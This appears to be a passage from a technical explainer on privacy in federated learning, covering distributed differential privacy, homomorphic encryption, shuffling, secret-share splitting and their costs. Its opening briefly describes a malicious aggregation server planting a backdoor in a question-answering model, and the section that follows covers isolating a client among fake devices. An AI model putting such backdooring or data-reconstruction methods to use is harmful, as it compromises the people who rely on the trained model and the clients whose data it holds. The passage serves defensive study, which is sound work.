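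Those general properties can be useful to an attacker. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies a malicious server that plants a backdoor in a question-answering model without any training data of its own. Secure aggregation did not stop the server from learning what kind of data the clients held, and it does not prevent the server from changing the finished model.

### Filling the round with fakes

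The server can also isolate a client by surrounding it with fake clients under the server's control, as in the flooding attack on a shuffler. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning* (2023) tested this with 50 participants, each holding 20 images and adding a small share of noise. When the target was the only real client, the server could separate 87 per cent of the target's images from one another, though in noisy form. This fell to 40 per cent with ten real clients and to zero with 40 real clients.

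The attack is realistic for phones. The same paper reports that Google researchers once added 189 fake devices to Gboard's training system as an experiment. Checking public keys prevents the server from impersonating a registered client, but it does not help if the server's operator also decides who can register.

### Adding noise to the sum

Distributed DP combines secure aggregation with noise. Each client adds a small share, and the server sees only the noisy sum. The masks work with remainders, so every value has to be a whole number. A typical round goes as follows:

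1. Each client shortens its update if its length exceeds a limit.
2. It multiplies the values by a fixed factor and rounds them at random. For example, 2.3 becomes 2 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3, so the result is right on average.
3. It adds a random whole number to each value.
4. It masks the result and sends it to the server.
5. The server recovers the noisy sum and reverses the scaling.

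Two kinds of whole-number noise are common. Discrete Gaussian noise gives each whole number k a probability proportional to e^(−k²/(2s²)), where s sets the amount of noise. Skellam noise is the difference between two independent Poisson random variables. The sum of many clients' Skellam noise is also Skellam noise, which simplifies the privacy proof. The sum of discrete Gaussian noise is only approximately discrete Gaussian.

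If 10,000 clients want the total noise to have a standard deviation of 100, each can add Skellam noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is the difference between two random counts that each average 0.5. Coarser rounding reduces the data clients send but makes the result less accurate. It also requires slightly more noise because it can slightly increase an update's norm. The range of remainders has to be large enough for the noisy sum. In the example with remainders after division by 100, the server would read a sum of 60 as −40.

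Apart from rounding, secure aggregation gives a result as accurate as if a trusted server had added the noise once. Shuffling is nearly as accurate for yes/no answers, but it has no comparable advantage over local noise when each client sends a long update as a single message. *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) proves that clients can still benefit from one another's noise when they take several training steps before sending an update.

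With secure aggregation, each client's share of the noise provides almost no protection by itself. In a round with 1,000 clients, each adds noise with about 1/32 of the total standard deviation, and only that noise protects a client if the server isolates it. An isolated client that sends a noisy update through a shuffler still keeps its local privacy level ε₀. Dropouts and colluders also reduce the total noise under secure aggregation.

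Clients can use secure aggregation and also add enough noise to protect themselves if it fails. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) takes this approach and reports that the combination leaks less than either method alone. The drawback is the lower accuracy of local DP.

### Hiding even the sum

Ordinary secure aggregation reveals a new sum in every round. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers. The model stays encrypted throughout training, so neither the server nor the clients can read it. To check progress, the server adds noise to a copy of the encrypted model, which the clients then jointly decrypt. Training continues from the version without noise.

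One experiment compared encryption with adding local noise to every update. The task was to recognise handwritten characters, with 100 clients, five of them selected for each of 500 rounds. At the higher of two noise levels, the test loss (a measure of error) was 1.09 with encryption and 2.37 with local noise, and the estimated ε was 4.32 with encryption and 7.26 with local noise. Both figures were better with encryption because the noise did not build up in the model and the adversary never saw an individual client's noisy update.

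These ε values are estimates based on how well particular attacks worked, so a stronger attack could reveal more. The encryption was only simulated, and Yıldırım and colleagues cite a report that fully encrypted training of a single small image model can take up to a week. All 100 clients have to be present to decrypt anything, and the main privacy analysis assumes that the server, which adds the noise, does not collude with them. The study does not compare this approach with distributed DP, which would also hide individual updates and take much less computation.

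### Shuffling pieces to get only the sum

A shuffler can also hide everything except the sum if clients split their values into random pieces, as Ishai and colleagues proposed in 2006. Suppose each hospital splits its value for the first weight into two pieces, again using remainders after division by 100:

- A splits 8 into 31 and 77.
- B splits 98, which stands for −2, into 45 and 53.
- C splits 12 into 60 and 52.

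The shuffler mixes all six pieces, and the server receives 52, 31, 53, 77, 60 and 45. They add up to 318, which leaves the correct remainder of 18.

Two pieces per client are too few, however. Three clients produce six pieces, which can be paired in only 15 ways. If the server knows that every value lies between −15 and 15, it can rule out all but three of these pairings. All three contain the value 8, so the server learns that at least one client's value is 8.

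If each of the three hospitals sends ten pieces, there are about 5.5 trillion ways to assign the pieces to the hospitals, but only 10,000 combinations of three remainders give the right sum. Each combination fits about 555 million assignments on average, so the server has practically no way to tell which combination is correct. Larger groups need fewer pieces per client because there are more ways to mix them.

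Conversely, Bell and colleagues used secure aggregation to build a shuffler. In a simple version, each client takes a long list of zeros and writes its message in one randomly chosen position. The sum of the lists then contains all the messages but does not show who wrote them. With three clients and 100 positions, two messages have a 3 per cent chance of landing in the same place and becoming unreadable. The list is also 100 times as long as a message, so the method suits short reports better than model updates.

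Some recent systems use both techniques. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers shuffle updates that have been split into secret shares, each add noise, and compute the sum. Two servers hold a copy of each share, so they can detect tampering by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data.

### Which is cheaper?

Athanasiou and colleagues compared the overhead of secure aggregation with that of their remainder scheme, which shuffles bits. A mix network needs only one honest server, so they chose a version of secure aggregation that also tolerates almost any number of dishonest participants. In this version, each client splits every parameter into shares for all the other clients, and rebuilding a value takes n − 1 shares, where n is the number of clients.

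Secure aggregation sends much more data than the remainder scheme. With ten clients and five decimal places, a number large enough for the sum takes 21 bits, so nine shares take 189 bits per parameter. The remainder scheme takes 58 bits, and ordinary federated learning takes 32. With 10,000 clients and 16 decimal places, the remainder scheme takes 440 bits per parameter, while secure aggregation takes about 83 kilobytes.

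The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues avoids this overhead because clients share only keys and seeds, which do not get longer as the update grows. Even with the strictest threshold, ten clients would send about 21 bits per parameter plus about 2 kilobytes of keys and shares. That is less than the remainder scheme needs, and the server learns only the sum.

Athanasiou and colleagues are right that a strict threshold makes secure aggregation fragile, since a single dropout would stop the round in their version. Their claim that a mix network can still deliver its output if only one server remains does not hold for a chain with layered encryption, where every server has to remove its own layer. The main advantage of a shuffler, which matters more for phones than for hospitals, is that a client can send its update and leave, whereas secure aggregation needs the client for four or five exchanges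 per round.

The table compares the main options. The amounts of data are for 10,000 clients and a million 32-bit parameters, and exclude the traffic between shuffling servers.

| | Shuffled noisy updates | Shuffled pieces | Secure aggregation | Distributed DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be honest | The shuffler, or one server in a mix network, and many clients | The shuffler, or one server in a mix network, and at least two clients | More than two thirds of clients if the server may collude with some | The same, and they must add their noise |
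| What the server sees | Every noisy update, without names | The exact sum | The exact sum | The noisy sum |
| If clients drop out | The round continues | The round continues if each client sends all its pieces or none | The round continues if enough clients remain to remove the masks | The same, with less noise |
| Data per client | 4 MB | About 48 MB | About 8 MB | About 8 MB |
| Filtering bad updates | Possible, but noise hides some attacks | Needs proofs from clients | Needs proofs from clients | Needs proofs from clients |
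| Protection left if the server isolates a client | Local privacy level ε₀ | None | None | A small share of the noise |
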